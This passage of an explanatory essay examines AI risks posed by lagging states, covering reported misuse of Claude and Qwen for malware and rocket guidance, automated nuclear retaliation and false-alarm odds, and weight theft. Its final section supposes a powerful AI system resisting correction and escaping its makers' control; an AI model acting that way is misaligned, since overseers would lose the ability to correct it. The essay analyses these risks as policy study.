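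Anthropic could detect these users and cut them off because they had to go through its service, but no company can do that with an open-weight model running on a government's own computers. FT中文网's *How Iran’s military harnesses ChatGPT* reports that Iran runs much of its AI on closed networks, using open-source and locally designed models. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that used Qwen to generate its commands, and linked the malware with moderate confidence to Russian military hackers.

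The Washington Institute describes a group in Yemen, in territory held by the Iranian-backed Houthis, that used Claude to develop guidance software for a rocket. After a test apparently failed, the group used AI to investigate the failure and built simulation tools that would keep working if it lost access to Claude. Anthropic found no evidence of a working weapon.

The best precedents for a lagging state losing control of copied technology are two cyberattacks from 2017, which predate today's AI models. That May, North Korean hackers released WannaCry, a program that spread by itself using an attack tool stolen from the US National Security Agency. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. In June, Russian military hackers used the same tool in NotPetya, an attack aimed at Ukraine. It spread around the world, did an estimated $10 billion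 of damage and also hit companies in Russia. Neither government needed to be near the technological frontier to cause this harm, though the harm was far from catastrophic.

### Automating nuclear retaliation

In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argue that states are more likely to use risky forms of automation if they fear losing the ability to strike back after a nuclear attack. A state whose weapons would survive an attack can wait to see whether a warning is real, while a state with vulnerable weapons may have only minutes to decide. Automation could speed up its response, or let the response go ahead if an attack killed the ruler and left nobody to give the order.

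The Soviet Union built something close to this in the 1980s, a system called Perimeter. Once commanders had activated it, it would check for signs of nuclear explosions and for a loss of contact with the high command. If it found both, a small crew in a bunker could order the remaining missiles to launch.

The main danger is a false alarm. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. If the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, an alarm will be genuine only about 1% of the time. If the chance is one in a thousand, as a government might believe during a crisis, the figure is 91%. So an insecure government has some reason to trust an alarm that a secure one would doubt. But if it overestimates its enemies' hostility, it will trust false alarms too readily. Nobody can be sure that the system would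 detect 99% of attacks, because no country has data from a real nuclear missile attack.

Later events give the argument some support. In October 2025 Putin announced a test of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone designed to carry a nuclear warhead. North Korea has claimed several tests of a nuclear underwater drone since 2023. American commanders have been more reluctant, and one told Congress in 2016 that he wanted to keep a crew on nuclear bombers. North Korea's 2022 law on automatic retaliation also fits the argument, and Khamenei's death may have made such plans more attractive to other rulers.

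But the law refers to a plan decided in advance, which could mean standing orders to officers, without any AI. No public evidence shows that any state lets software decide to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter but kept a human crew, even though it feared a surprise attack.

Insecure states also have other ways to protect their weapons. In 2023 North Korea tested a solid-fuelled long-range missile, which crews can hide more easily than a liquid-fuelled one. States may also want AI in their nuclear forces for reasons other than insecurity. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of America's nuclear forces, said that AI would help commanders make decisions but must never decide for them. The record so far suggests that insecure states favour uncrewed weapons and orders given in advance, but it doesn't yet show that they will trust AI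 with the decision to launch.

### When recklessness could lead to a catastrophe

*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims its makers and users did not intend. It could be catastrophic in a system powerful enough to resist correction, but none of the three states can now build such a system. Suppose that a careful leader has one and a 5% chance of losing control of it. A reckless laggard has only a 1% chance of getting one, but would then have a 50% chance of losing control. The laggard's overall risk is 0.5%, a tenth of the leader's, but it would rise to 50% if the laggard were certain to get the system.

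Theft could bring this about suddenly, because a state that stole a frontier model's weights would not have to train the model. It would still need chips to run it, and the chip shortage would limit how many copies it could use.

If AI becomes dangerous at some fixed level of ability, cheaper training would eventually make that level affordable even on a small budget. But it would not help Russia, Iran and North Korea catch up with the leaders if the leaders' costs fell just as fast.

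Russia, Iran and North Korea are most likely to get more capable AI from stronger open-weight models, since these require neither theft nor large-scale training. That depends largely on whether China keeps publishing its best models. In July 2026, rb.ru reported that China may restrict foreigners' access to future ones.
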